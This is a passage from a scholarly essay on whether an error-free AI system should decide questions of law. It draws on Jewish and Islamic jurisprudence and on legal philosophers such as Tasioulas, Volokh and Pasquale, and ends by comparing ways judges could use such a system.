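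The law of the "rebellious elder" sets another limit. A scholar who defied the high court could face execution if he told people to act on his view, but he committed no offence if he went home and kept teaching that the court was wrong. Like Raz's idea of preemption, this rule restricts what people do and leaves them free to disagree.

The landlord who insists on his rent even after an error-free system has shown him that the ruling is wrong is like the scholar with the fat. The court has permitted him to take the money but has not ordered him to, so he can't use its ruling as an excuse. The tenant's position is different, because paying money she does not owe breaks no religious law.

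It is uncertain whether the landlord would count as someone who knows under Horayot. The rule is about scholars who can work out the answer themselves, whereas he is relying only on a machine's answer. But if he has excellent evidence that the machine is never wrong, it would be odd to excuse him just because he has not studied.

### A scroll checked by a computer

A Torah scroll is a handwritten copy of the Five Books of Moses, and a single missing letter makes it unfit for public reading. Computers are good at finding such mistakes. But Rabbi Menashe Klein, who wrote a large collection of legal rulings, reportedly preferred a scroll checked by a person who made mistakes to one checked by a computer that made none.

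The Israeli rabbi Yaakov Ariel reported Klein's remark, and another Israeli rabbi, Michael Abraham, quotes Ariel in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*. The English version is a machine translation from Hebrew, so Klein's exact words and reasons are uncertain. Ariel cited Klein to support his own view that a computer has no authority to decide halakhah, or Jewish religious law. Ariel said that halakhah depends on human common sense, and that if a computer's reasoning and a person's disagree, the person may be closer to the truth.

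Abraham replies that Ariel could mean two things. If Ariel fears that the machine will make mistakes, people can test it, for example by giving it the examinations for new rabbis or asking a panel of poskim (rabbis qualified to rule on halakhah) to assess its rulings. A rabbi who passed every examination can also make mistakes. These tests have the limits described earlier.

If Ariel means that a machine lacks authority however accurate it is, Abraham disagrees entirely, because he thinks today's poskim (rabbis who decide questions of Jewish law) have no such authority either and rule only as experts. In his view, a machine with the same expertise could do the same. He finds Klein's preference for a person absurd because he sees no reason for it if the computer finds the truth more often.

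Checking a scroll is mostly a question of fact, like calling balls and strikes, because whether a letter is there does not depend on who looks. Klein has a better case when a letter is cracked or badly formed. The Talmud's test for some doubtful letters is to ask a child of average intelligence to read them. If the correct answer therefore depends on how an ordinary person reads the letter, a scanner that measures the ink to a hundredth of a millimetre could still be wrong. Abraham could answer that a good enough machine would predict the child's reading, but that reading would still be the standard for judging the machine.

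### Who has binding authority in Jewish law

Abraham bases his reply on a distinction he draws in *Philosophy of Halakha*, a series of lectures, between expert authority, which he calls "substantive", and binding authority, which he calls "formal". He says formal authority can govern only what people do. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, could forbid an act on the Sabbath even to someone who thought the Torah allowed it, but it could not make him believe that it was light outside when he could see that it was dark.

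On his account, formal authority in Jewish law has only a few sources:

- **The Sanhedrin.** The command not to deviate from the judges applied to this court, which ceased to exist after the chain of rabbinic ordination broke. One medieval work extends the command to the sages of every generation, but Abraham thinks that does not fit the verse.
- **The Talmud.** It binds because the sages of Israel accepted it as a whole.
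- **A court hearing a case.** It binds the parties who come before it.
- **A community's rabbi.** He has whatever authority the community has agreed to give him, perhaps over the synagogue but not over people's homes.

Abraham supports this with a medieval ruling by Rabbi Asher ben Jehiel, known as the Rosh, that scholars may dispute even their greatest predecessors on anything the Talmud does not explicitly settle. He also discusses a rule that lets a scholar attribute his own opinion to a famous rabbi so that people will take it seriously. He argues that this would be a serious deception if famous rabbis could bind people, but is more tolerable if listeners are supposed to weigh an expert's opinion and make up their own minds. By contrast, a forgery of a lost part of the Jerusalem Talmud caused outrage because readers would have thought they had to obey it.

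Many rabbis would reject part of this account, because they hold that later authorities may not contradict the great medieval ones. If they are right, a machine could not overrule those authorities however accurate it was. It could still apply their rulings, so the disagreement matters most when the machine finds that a medieval authority made a mistake.

Abraham's position weakens premise 5 less than it might seem to. He says that most halakhic rulings don't involve a power to bind anyone, so a machine doesn't need that power to make them. He does not claim that an accurate machine would acquire it. An observant Jew who asks whether she may eat something wants a correct answer, as premise 4 assumes, and nobody will enforce it. Abraham accepts that a Sanhedrin of machines would raise a separate question.

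Abraham also limits premise 4 in his lectures. He holds that a scholar qualified to rule must follow his own understanding, even when a greater expert disagrees and is probably right. He cites the Talmud's explanation that the law does not follow Rabbi Meir because his colleagues could not grasp the full depth of his reasoning. If the aim were always to adopt the best mind's answer, that depth would have been a reason to follow him.

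The sixteenth-century Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, went further and condemned scholars who rule correctly from a law code without understanding the reasons, comparing them to a blind man on a road. He wrote that God prefers a scholar who reasons from the Talmud and gets the answer wrong. A rabbi who copied out a machine's answer would be open to the same criticism.

This sounds close to Klein's preference for the person who errs, which Abraham dismisses. The two are consistent if the value lies in legal reasoning, because checking a scroll for missing letters involves hardly any. On that view, a layperson may rely on the machine, while a scholar has to study its arguments and decide for himself. Some rulings will then be wrong. The Maharal's position is attractive only if reasoning about the Torah is worth those errors, and a person who receives a wrong ruling may see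 this differently from the scholar.

### Cherlow's objections

Yuval Cherlow, another Israeli rabbi, discussed machine rulings in a lecture at Bar-Ilan University. According to Abraham, he had three objections even to a system that never errs.

**Institutional authority.** Halakhah lets only authorized people act as judges and excludes several groups, including non-Jews, so a machine seems ineligible. Abraham answers that these rules apply only to bodies with formal authority. He adds that a community can give formal authority to anyone it likes, even a cattle herder.

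**Rulings for individuals.** Cherlow said that a machine derives conclusions from principles and circumstances, while a good rabbi rules differently for different people. He cited Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, who allowed a blind person to bring a guide dog into a synagogue. In Cherlow's view, Feinstein saw that the answer had to be yes for human reasons, then looked for legal arguments to support it.

Abraham thinks a machine might learn to do this, but his more basic objection is that it isn't the rabbi's job. He thinks an expert should set out the permissible options and the drawbacks of each, and the person who asked should choose. An error-free machine should likewise offer such a list when a question is open. But this approach works best when the choice affects only the person who asked. Allowing a guide dog in a synagogue affects the whole congregation, including anyone who is afraid of dogs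 or thinks the dog violates the holiness of the place, so someone has to decide for everyone.

**Human attention.** People often bring a question to a rabbi because they want a relationship with him, and a machine can't offer one. Abraham replies that such people should go to a rabbi, but that their preference is no reason to forbid others from asking a machine.

That reply is convincing if attention only comforts the person asking, but attention may also improve the answer. Chaim Hillel Raskin, a Chabad rabbi in Israel, writes in *AI Paskening Halacha* that rabbis have long been reluctant to answer some questions by phone or text because so much depends on who is asking. He adds that they give conflicting rulings on what looks like the same question. In his view, a ruling requires knowing how observant the person is and how pressing the need is. A system that receives only a typed question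 would lack those facts, and people may not know to mention them.

Raskin also doubts that books contain everything a rabbi needs. Rabbis learn through apprenticeship which minority opinions they may combine to reach a lenient ruling, and each community has its own tradition. A machine that had read every legal source would miss whatever nobody wrote down. This is an objection to premise 2, and it might not hold for a machine trained on records of rabbis at work.

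### Whether a ruling is a religious act

The Orthodox rabbi Gil Student offers a more basic objection in Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*, based on the difference between looking up a ruling and making one. Students may not issue rulings in their teacher's presence, but a medieval authority allowed them to repeat a published ruling there because that is only looking it up. Rabbi Student is happy for machines to look up rulings, which an AI with perfect recall might do better than people.

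Student argues that a new ruling does more than give information. The Talmud says that after one rabbi has forbidden something, another may not permit it. One explanation is that the first ruling changed the thing's religious status. If a rabbi rules that a chicken is not kosher, it is not kosher for the person who asked. Some authorities also count issuing a ruling as a commandment itself. Student infers that only someone bound by the commandments can issue one. This includes Jewish women and even children but excludes non-Jews and machines.

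He offers this as a suggestion and admits he knows of no text that bars a learned non-Jew from deciding halakhah. His account also has trouble explaining mistakes. If a chicken had no status until a rabbi ruled on it, the rabbi could never be wrong. Yet the Talmud lets people reverse a ruling that overlooked an explicit source, so the law must exist before the ruling. A more moderate version avoids this problem. The sources determine what the rabbi should rule, but his ruling gives the chicken a legal status, just as a guilty verdict gives a person one even if the jury was wrong.

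Student and Abraham would give different advice to someone who asks a machine about a chicken and is told it is forbidden. Student does not count the machine's answer as a ruling, so the questioner is free to ask a rabbi, who may permit the chicken. Abraham treats the answer as an expert opinion, so if the questioner has good reason to think the machine is more reliable than the rabbi, the rabbi's permission gives her little reason to eat the chicken.

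*AI and Jewish Law* reports that GPT-4 could make claims about novel questions when given rabbinic sources. Student (2025), in *Can AI ever replace a posek?*, describes a program from the Israeli organization Dicta that writes answers in the style of a classical rabbinic opinion. He did not think it performed as well as a competent rabbi, but his main objection would apply even if it did.

### Help from heaven

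Raskin adds that God helps an upright rabbi to rule correctly, and that a knowledgeable person or computer cannot count on such help. He repeats a story about the Noda Biyehuda, an eighteenth-century rabbi whom people challenged with a series of questions when he was young. He answered every question correctly except one they had made up, because God had not helped him with a question nobody needed answered.

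Student is not persuaded by such arguments. If God helps the rabbi for the sake of the person who asks, Student sees no reason why God could not help that person through an AI.

As an argument about accuracy, the claim that rabbis receive divine help is an objection to premise 2. Such help would give them an advantage over an ordinary machine, but it could not make them more accurate than one that never errs. If the story is right, the advantage would also be very hard to test, because rabbis would do worse on made-up examination questions than on real ones. A machine that beat them in an examination might still be less reliable on the questions people actually bring.

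Raskin also has arguments that do not depend on accuracy. He cites the verse about "the judge" of one's own day, which Maimonides used against prophets, and concludes that only a soul in a body can communicate the Torah's ruling. Abraham would reply that the verse concerns formal authority, so their dispute again depends on whether a modern rabbi has that authority.

### The Conservative movement's ruling

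Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, considered artificial intelligence before chatbots became common. Its law committee approved the opinion *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) by 18 votes to none. The opinion covers Sabbath work by machines, life-and-death decisions, and whether a robot could perform a commandment or count as a person. It does not address whether a machine may decide questions of Jewish law, though some of its reasoning is relevant.

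Nevins accepts that an autonomous car might analyse an accident better than its passengers could, but he concludes that only humans have the right and the responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, because a moral agent needs a sense of mortality, responsibility and guilt. He says people must authorize any lethal action, and a machine should consult them whenever lives are at stake. He makes an exception to consultation when the delay would itself endanger life, which shows that he gives some weight to results.

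Nevins draws on older discussions of nonhuman helpers to consider whether a machine can perform a commandment. If someone sends food by elephant to extend the distance he may walk on the Sabbath, the arrangement is invalid unless a person receives the food from the elephant and completes the act. Nevins also discusses Zvi Ashkenazi, a seventeenth-century rabbi who wondered whether a golem, a man made by mystical means, could be one of the ten people required for certain prayers, and decided that it could not. Nevins concludes that machines may help with a commandment but that a person must perform it.

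If making a ruling is a commandment, as Student believes, then under Nevins's conclusion a machine could collect the sources and draft an answer, but a rabbi would have to issue it. If a ruling is only expert advice, as Abraham believes, the conclusion does not apply, just as it would not apply to a thermometer that helps someone decide whether he is too ill to fast.

### Is every qualified jurist right?

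Muslim jurists disagreed about premise 1. When the Quran and the reported sayings of Muhammad do not clearly settle a question, a qualified jurist, or *mujtahid*, has to work out the answer by his own effort. Two jurists may do this equally well and still disagree. A well-known saying of Muhammad promises a judge who makes this effort two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong.

Jurists sometimes called the fallibilists took this literally. They held that God has one correct answer to each question, and that one jurist finds it while the others make an honest mistake, which God excuses and even rewards. Their opponents, the infallibilists, held that every qualified jurist who does his best is right. The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111), among the most prominent infallibilists, argued that where the texts are inconclusive, God has not fixed an answer for jurists to find, and each must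 follow the view that seems most probable to him after a full search.

Both sides used the example of travellers who want to pray towards Mecca but can't tell which way it lies. Each works out a direction from the stars or the wind, and they disagree. A fallibilist points out that Mecca is in only one place, so at most one of them is facing it. An infallibilist answers that God requires travellers only to face the direction that their best efforts indicate, and all of them do.

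The saying about rewards favours the fallibilists, since it describes a judge who is wrong. Infallibilists could reply that the judge is wrong about what he was trying to find out, such as who owned a disputed camel, but has still done exactly what God asked of him.

For a fallibilist, an error-free system would be very valuable because it would reveal answers that jurists have sought for centuries. For an infallibilist, it could correct a jurist who had overlooked a text or reasoned carelessly, but on an inconclusive question it would have no answer to find. But if one of the travellers had a reliable compass, he could hardly claim to have done his best without looking at it. Even on the infallibilist view, access to a good system might change what counts as a full search, though it would not make the system's answer correct in advance.

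Islamic law also gives expert authority and binding authority to different people. A mufti answers questions with a fatwa, which does not bind the person who asked. A judge, or *qadi*, issues judgments that the parties must obey. An accurate machine would compete with the mufti long before it competed with the judge, much as Abraham's machine competes with the posek rather than the Sanhedrin.

Muslim jurists debated a version of premise 4. Many Sunni jurists let a layperson follow any qualified mufti, while some required him to seek out the most learned. Among Twelver Shia Muslims, the prevailing modern view is that laypeople should follow the most learned jurist. But the jurist must normally also be alive, sane, an adult and of upright character, so a machine would not qualify even if it knew more than any human.

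Sunni jurists generally hold that one judge's reasoned opinion does not overturn another's. A later judge may reverse a decision that contradicts a clear text or an established consensus, but not one he would merely have reasoned differently. A machine would be most useful for finding decisions that contradict a text or consensus, where its accuracy can correct a mistake. Reopening a case over a difference in reasoning would replace one defensible view with another.

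Most Muslim jurists concluded that a judgment controls what officials do but does not make it lawful before God for the winner to keep what he knows belongs to someone else. They based this on a warning Muhammad is reported to have given litigants. He said that one of them might argue better than the other, and that if he awarded that person something that belonged to the opponent, he was giving him a piece of hellfire. The warning is about judges whom eloquence has misled on the facts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a landlord who knows that the court has misread the law, so he would have to give back any rent the bailiff collected for him.

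## Reasons, participation and responsibility in judging

Some legal scholars would object to a legislature giving the system the work of the courts, even if every ruling it made on a question of law were correct. They think it matters how a court reaches its decision, and that people lose something if nobody understands their case, listens to them or takes responsibility for the result.

### The view that only the output counts

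Volokh disagrees, saying people should judge a machine by its results, not its process, as they would with a program that diagnoses illness reliably. He imagines two machine judges. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Only Hal seems to follow rules, but Volokh argues that "rule-following is as rule-following does" and would choose Robby if experts found its opinions more consistent with the law.

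He likewise values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair, sound and efficient rulings. He thinks a machine could produce compassionate judgments even if it is incapable of compassion. According to the philosopher Tasioulas in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Richard Susskind, who writes about online courts, makes a similar argument. Susskind calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

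Volokh still wants a machine judge to give reasons for its rulings. Its written opinions would be people's only reason to trust it, so he expects it to write more of them than human judges, who often decide a motion in one line. The opinions would have to support the ruling but need not describe how the machine reached it.

Tasioulas thinks process can obviously matter in itself. For example, people have reason to choose their own spouse even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. But this example doesn't easily apply to courts. Someone whose parents choose her husband loses a decision that was hers to make, whereas the tenant was never going to decide her own case. Critics therefore have to explain what she loses if a machine decides it instead of a judge.

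### Being guided by the law

Tasioulas bases his answer on the rule of law, which he understands narrowly. He uses Lon Fuller's eight principles, including that laws should be public, clear and stable. The last principle, congruence, requires officials to act in line with the law as announced. Otherwise people could not rely on the law when making plans. Tasioulas thinks these principles matter mainly because they respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and decide for themselves.

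An error-free system's rulings would always be in line with the law. Tasioulas argues that this is not enough:

1. The rule of law exists to respect people who act on reasons.
2. Officials fully respect such people only if the law guides their decisions and they can justify those decisions by it.
3. A machine's decisions can match the law, but the law does not guide the machine as it guides a person.

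Therefore, replacing judges with machines makes the rule of law less complete, even if the rulings are correct.

Tasioulas illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor hurries from one slave to the next, prescribes by trial and error, and explains nothing. The free-born doctor studies the causes of the disease and talks with the patient and his friends. He learns from them, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes only with consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine trained on a large dataset.

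The free-born doctor sounds better partly because he probably cures more people. To judge his manner separately, suppose the slave doctor always prescribes the right treatment and the free-born doctor is right 80% of the time. A patient with a dangerous infection should go to the slave doctor. The patient would still have good reason to want an explanation, but he could get it from someone else after taking the medicine.

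Tasioulas doubts that a machine could provide the right kind of explanation. Perhaps nobody knows why the machine reached its result, or the explanation is too technical for most people. The explanation may also describe a process that does nothing to justify the ruling. For example, one image program learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and Lex Machina, a commercial program, predicts the outcome of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Finally, a machine might produce a good legal justification that played no part in its decision, which Tasioulas calls "fool's gold".

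The wolf and patent programs are poor models for an error-free system. The wolf program would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, and the patent program might keep predicting the same winners for a while after Congress changed patent law. An error-free system would have to change its answer if the legislature replaced "in writing" with "on paper", and keep the same answer if the landlord merely hired a different lawyer. Tasioulas says reasons assure litigants that a ruling did not match the law by coincidence. A system whose answers changed whenever the law did, and never for irrelevant reasons, would provide much of that assurance however it worked inside.

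His point about "fool's gold" is harder to answer, because the system's written reasons might still not be its real ones. Volokh replies that people often can't tell why they reached a judgment either, and give whatever reasons they hope will persuade. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, sympathy affected the judges' rulings but not their written reasons. Tasioulas answers that a human judge can at least live up to the ideal of giving her real reasons, so people can hope that she will. That hope has some value, but it doesn't help a litigant whose judge failed to do so.

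Tasioulas's argument is therefore a good reason to reject machines that decide cases on irrelevant facts. When applied to an error-free system, the argument shows that litigants should receive a sound justification they can understand, but it does not show that only a human could write one.

### Syntax and understanding

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to machines that base their predictions on patterns of syntax, even if those predictions are accurate. The objection assumes that people should win or lose on grounds relevant to their case. For example, a tenant would rightly be upset to learn that she lost because of the number of subordinate clauses in her lease.

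An error-free system could not work from syntax alone, if syntax means grammar. "The tenant notified the landlord" and "the landlord notified the tenant" have the same grammar, but which one is true may decide who owes the rent. The system has to distinguish them, so it must respond to who did what.

The objection could also mean that computers process symbols, including words, without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made this point with his Chinese Room thought experiment, which *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) applies to law. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with an English rulebook. People pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters, and the book tells him which characters to pass back. They think he understands Chinese, but he is only matching symbols.

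Kerr and Mathen make a related argument, which Volokh quotes. They say that following a rule means taking part in a human form of life, and that a machine has had no childhood or adolescence in which to learn how.

Even if Searle, Kerr and Mathen are right that the system doesn't understand the tenant's lease or follow rules as people do, it might still respond to exactly the legally relevant facts and ignore all others. The tenant would then have no reason to complain that her case was decided on something irrelevant. Avery notes that some philosophers deny that computers really do mathematics, but most people don't mind as long as the answers are correct. The objection from syntax succeeds against an error-free system only if law differs from mathematics in this respect.

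### Whether flawless output would be law

Avery calls accuracy, bias and transparency the "easy" problems of AI in law, because people can at least imagine how to solve them. The "hard" problem is whether a machine's ruling would be law in the full sense, even if every word matched what a human court would have written. He leaves that question open. He borrows the terms "easy" and "hard" from the philosopher David Chalmers's work on consciousness.

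Avery explains the problem with two identical apples. You recognize the first as food, but the second gives you no sense that it is edible or worth keeping. He says a reasonable observer might conclude that the second isn't an apple. People likewise feel that law has a claim to their respect, which the legal philosopher Donald Regan called its "halo". Avery thinks machine rulings that lacked this halo might not fully be law.

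The comparison is not convincing. An apple is still an apple even if someone with food poisoning feels only disgust at it. Surveys can show whether people respect a machine's rulings less, but a ruling's perceived legitimacy does not determine whether it is law.

Avery sorts the philosophical arguments into two groups. Arguments in the first group start from the idea that law depends on people deliberating together. Aristotle thought a good citizen should know both how to rule and how to be ruled. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that rules are valid only if everyone they might affect could agree to them in rational discussion. On this view, a machine's answer, even if correct, would lack the shared deliberation that makes law legitimate.

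These arguments, like Hershovitz's case for democratic procedures, apply best to making law, which judges do mainly when they answer open questions. Avery mostly treats judges and legislators together, which makes the argument seem to cover more of a judge's work than it does.

Avery also considers the reply that law's authority comes from its formal source, so a machine's rulings would be law once a legislature had properly authorized them. He answers that this establishes only legal validity, not the legitimacy that comes from shared deliberation. That may be right, but the bailiff can enforce an order as long as it is valid. Avery's hard problem is better understood as whether people would have good reason to respect such orders.

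**First-person judgment.** Avery's second group of arguments draws on the law professor Joshua Davis, who holds that legal judgment sometimes requires moral judgment, and that moral judgment requires a conscious being with a point of view. On this view, such a being can adopt a reason as its own and accept criticism for acting on it, while a machine could at best produce the words such a being would use.

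The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that consciousness may be an illusion, in which case a machine's lack of it might matter less. Avery answers that people still treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas AI systems so far do not claim to do either.

We can see where Davis's argument applies without settling what consciousness is. If Hart is right, judges make moral choices mainly where it is unclear how a rule applies, so the argument is a reason to leave those questions to people. If Dworkin is right, moral judgment is part of finding the law, and the argument covers many more cases. Supporters of the system can reply that an error-free machine would, by assumption, also get the moral part right. Davis could still object that nobody would hold the moral view behind the ruling. This objection is serious when a court rules on what equality requires, but it hardly matters when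 the question is whether a statute counts email as writing.

### Being heard

*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) is mainly about communication between people. Pasquale thinks a just legal process requires a responsible person to explain decisions in ordinary language. He sees law as a system of social relationships, not only as information about how to behave. He contrasts judges with weather forecasters, who have no duty to understand anyone's interests or arguments.

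His example of fully automated law is a red-light camera that fines a driver and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. The camera has no prejudices, but a driver who crossed the line to let an ambulance pass could not explain this to anyone.

That driver might have a defence the camera missed, so her complaint is partly about accuracy. Avery gives a case where accuracy is not at issue. A woman contests a fine in a small-claims court, and a machine considers her statement, applies the rules perfectly, and sends her a correct written decision. He thinks she still missed something, because people expect a hearing to involve someone who listens, explains how their arguments affected the decision, and takes responsibility for it.

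Tasioulas calls the missing element reciprocity. The woman used her reason to follow the law, and a human judge uses reason to apply it, so each recognizes the other as someone who can act on reasons. He compares a trial to the conversation between Plato's free-born doctor and his patient.

The best reply is that a machine could provide much of this. It could answer every argument the woman makes and tell her which facts would have changed the result. That is more than litigants get from a one-line ruling. It could also answer her questions for as long as she liked, which few courts have time to do.

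Even so, an error-free system would change the purpose of legal argument. A lawyer may change a judge's mind about the law, but a system that already knows every legal argument could learn only facts from him. Plato's doctor learns from his patients as well as teaching them, but on questions of law the system could only teach.

If the woman argues only because she wants to win, she loses nothing by not being heard, since the system already gives her the best result the law allows. But she may also want a part in decisions about her own life, and a correct ruling does not replace that. Tasioulas is right that being heard can have value apart from the result. He leaves open how much, and accepts that this value shrinks, perhaps to nothing, if a court's decisions systematically depart from the law.

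American asylum cases are an extreme example of disagreement between judges. Tasioulas repeats a finding from *Noise* that, among judges who were randomly assigned applications, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant may highly value a hearing before a person, but it is little comfort if she loses and another judge would probably have admitted her.

### Judges who could stand in the defendant's place

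Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer a reason for human judges that does not depend on what a machine can understand or explain. As Avery summarizes their view, whoever judges others under the law in a democracy should also be subject to it. A judge who sends a thief to prison could go to prison herself if she stole. On this view, a machine should not judge because it could not face the same punishment.

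A judge is often very unlikely to end up in the defendant's position. A judge who owns her house won't face eviction, and an adult can no longer commit a crime as a child. The argument therefore has to rely on judges being subject to the same law, however unlikely they are to break it.

One purpose of that requirement is restraint, since people may apply a rule less harshly if they have to live under it too. But an error-free system needs no such restraint on a determinate question, because it never goes beyond what the law requires.

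Another purpose is equality, since nobody should be above the law. A king who judges his subjects but answers to no court has a privilege they lack. A machine with no interests gains nothing from being exempt, but its owners and the legislators who adopted it might, so it should also decide their cases.

The argument is more persuasive when a judge has a choice of sentences. If the law permits anything from two to five years, a judge who knows she could be sentenced under the same law has a reason to take the extra years seriously. An offender may also reasonably want someone who knows what prison would mean for herself to make that choice.

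Mercy raises a similar issue. As Tasioulas notes, sentencing guidelines sometimes make an offender's repentance a ground for leniency, and an error-free system could apply those guidelines correctly. But if mercy means going beyond what the law provides, whether to show it is not a question of law, and the system's accuracy on such questions is no reason to let it decide. Role-reversibility is therefore a good reason to leave some decisions about punishment to people, but a weak reason to have a judge rather than the system decide whether an email is "in writing".

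### Who answers for a ruling

A person can take responsibility for a decision by standing behind it as her own, by accepting blame for it, or by repairing the harm it does. Tasioulas is mostly concerned with the first, which he calls answerability. A human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to her ruling as what the law requires. Litigants can value these commitments even if they strongly disagree with her. Tasioulas thinks a machine can't make them, so it couldn't answer for a ruling as she does, even if it could explain the ruling perfectly.

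Tasioulas calls it a "vitally important point" that people built the machine, chose its data and decided to use it, but he thinks their responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. A judge answers to the tenant for the ruling in her case, while designers answer in a general way to everyone the machine affects, often for rulings they did not foresee.

Pasquale agrees that automation moves responsibility to programmers without removing it. He wants particular people to be responsible for explaining a program's judgments. In practice, though, responsibility can disappear. He points out that companies selling legal software often exclude or limit their liability in their contracts.

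Human judges' responsibility is also limited. In England and the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge for a mistaken ruling. The tenant's judge has to give reasons and may be criticized or have her ruling appealed, but she won't have to repay the rent if she is wrong. A legislature could require whoever runs the system to compensate people for its mistakes, a remedy litigants usually lack now.

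If the system never erred, nobody would have to answer for its mistakes of law. But someone would still have to answer for other things:

- **The facts.** Someone decides what goes into the file. If a clerk leaves out the clause about registered post, the system may correctly answer the wrong question.
- **Open questions.** If the law permits two answers, someone has to choose between them or decide how the system will choose.
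- **Unjust laws.** A human judge could resign rather than apply the Fugitive Slave Act. A system that only answered questions of law would apply it correctly, so someone would have to answer for letting it do so.
- **The machine itself.** Volokh warns that hackers could alter a machine judge, and that one program might decide every case in a jurisdiction. Someone has to make sure that the system in use is still the one that people tested.

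Even an error-free system would need people to take responsibility for its rulings, though they would not have to work out the law themselves. They would have to do more than sign whatever the system produced, because a judge who signed hundreds of machine rulings a day without reading them could not meaningfully answer for them. In 2023, the English appeal judge Colin Birss said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the result in a judgment. He could take responsibility for the paragraph because he already knew the answer.

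Avery cites evidence that people tend to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and to feel less personal responsibility. This would matter most for open questions and unjust laws, where a person's own judgment is needed. On a determinate question, a judge could reasonably say that she relied on the system because of its record, and explain why its argument was sound.

### A litigant who loses through human error

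These objections are harder to defend to someone who lost because a human judge made a mistake. Suppose the statute in the tenant's case clearly counts email as writing. Her judge had access to an error-free system and knew how reliable it was, but ruled for the landlord without consulting it. The ruling binds the tenant, but she may still have a complaint about how the court treated her.

Without the system, her complaint would be weak. She could say the ruling was wrong, but a careful judge who makes an honest mistake has not treated her badly. If the judge could easily have found the correct answer and chose not to look, her complaint is much stronger. It resembles a client's complaint against a lawyer who never checked whether the statute had changed.

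The judge could have consulted the system and still listened to the tenant, reasoned about the law herself and taken responsibility for her decision. After the hearing, she could have studied the system's answer and explained the ruling in her own words. The arguments for human judges support having a person in the courtroom, but they don't give her a reason to avoid finding out that she is wrong.

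It is less clear that the tenant has a complaint against a judge who consulted the system, studied its reasons and still disagreed. If she had followed it, she would have given a judgment she did not believe in. Tasioulas values judges who act on their own appreciation of the law, which seems to favour letting her rule as she thinks right.

Yet judges already apply precedents they think are mistaken. They say they disagree, explain why the precedent binds them, and remain answerable for the ruling. They could do the same if a statute required them to follow the system on determinate questions. Without such a statute, the judge is not obliged to follow the system, but the tenant can still object that the judge's ruling rests on the less probable reading of the law.

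Letting judges follow their own views also harms some people more than others. If judges are right 80% of the time, all 1,000 people who bring them a determinate question get a judge who reasons for herself, but 200 get a wrong answer. Those who lose because of a wrong answer bear the burden of a benefit that everyone shares. They could fairly ask the state for compensation, or for a way to correct the ruling before it becomes final.

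Now suppose the system decides the case correctly, and the landlord loses without a hearing before a human judge. He may also have a complaint, but the state owes him at most a chance to put his case to someone, not the rent. The tenant who loses through human error has a claim to a different result, which seems the more serious complaint in a dispute about money.

A criminal case may be different. Suppose a man commits a robbery, and a machine correctly convicts him and sends him a letter imposing the ten-year prison sentence the law requires. Tasioulas cites the philosopher Antony Duff and his colleagues, who think a trial is valuable because it calls offenders to account, not just because it establishes whether they are guilty. On that view, the state has wronged the man by convicting him without a trial, even though the verdict and sentence are correct. The landlord has much less to complain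 about if a machine correctly tells him that his tenant owes him nothing.

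## Ways to use a more accurate system, and what people accept

The tenant's judge could have consulted the system and still decided the case herself. Other arrangements fall between ignoring the system and obeying it. They differ in who has binding authority and how many mistakes they correct.

We can compare them using the earlier example of 1,000 determinate questions, a judge who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 230 questions, and the system is right on 190 of those. The results also depend on how people use the system, so each row of the table includes an assumption about that.

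| Arrangement | Who has the final say | Assumption | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system | Judge | None | 800 |
| Private reference tool | Judge | She asks about 300 questions and adopts the answers | 845 |
| Second opinion she must read | Judge | She changes her mind in half of the disagreements | 875 |
| Duty to give reasons for departing | Judge | She changes her mind in four-fifths of the disagreements | 920 |
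| Automatic appeal on disagreement | Appeal court | It is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 944 |
| First decision by the system, appeal to the judge | Judge | One loser in five appeals, whether or not the system was wrong | 920 |
| Arbitration by consent | System, for those who choose it | The parties to 200 disputes agree to it | 830 |
| Obey the system | System | None | 950 |

The table also assumes that the judge cannot tell which disagreements she has got wrong. If she can, the arrangements that leave her the final say do better.

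### Asking in private

Some judges already use AI as a reference tool. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, describe how Judge Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the trampoline question in *Snell* and tried chatbots because the dictionaries didn't help. Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, he considered whether an armed robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. This time he collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common.

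Newsom wrote about both experiments in concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result. These opinions are not binding, but other judges have taken up the idea. In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case in the District of Columbia, a dissenting judge included answers from ChatGPT, and a concurring judge raised concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias.

Newsom told readers what he had done, so they could criticize it. A judge who consults a chatbot without disclosing it gives the parties no chance to point out that she asked the wrong question. Nielsen and colleagues think such use would be hard to detect, because judges often decide cases in unpublished opinions.

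Litigants can consult a machine too. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026), a private body that runs arbitrations, announced a "Resolution Simulator" that gives one party to a construction dispute a simulated, non-binding decision. A similar tool for leases could help the tenant decide whether an appeal is worth the cost.

Most people use ordinary chatbots instead. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal advice. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking a second model, but far more often people acted on it without mentioning any check. Some may have checked without saying so, but the pattern is worrying because it is hard for a layperson to notice a mistake.

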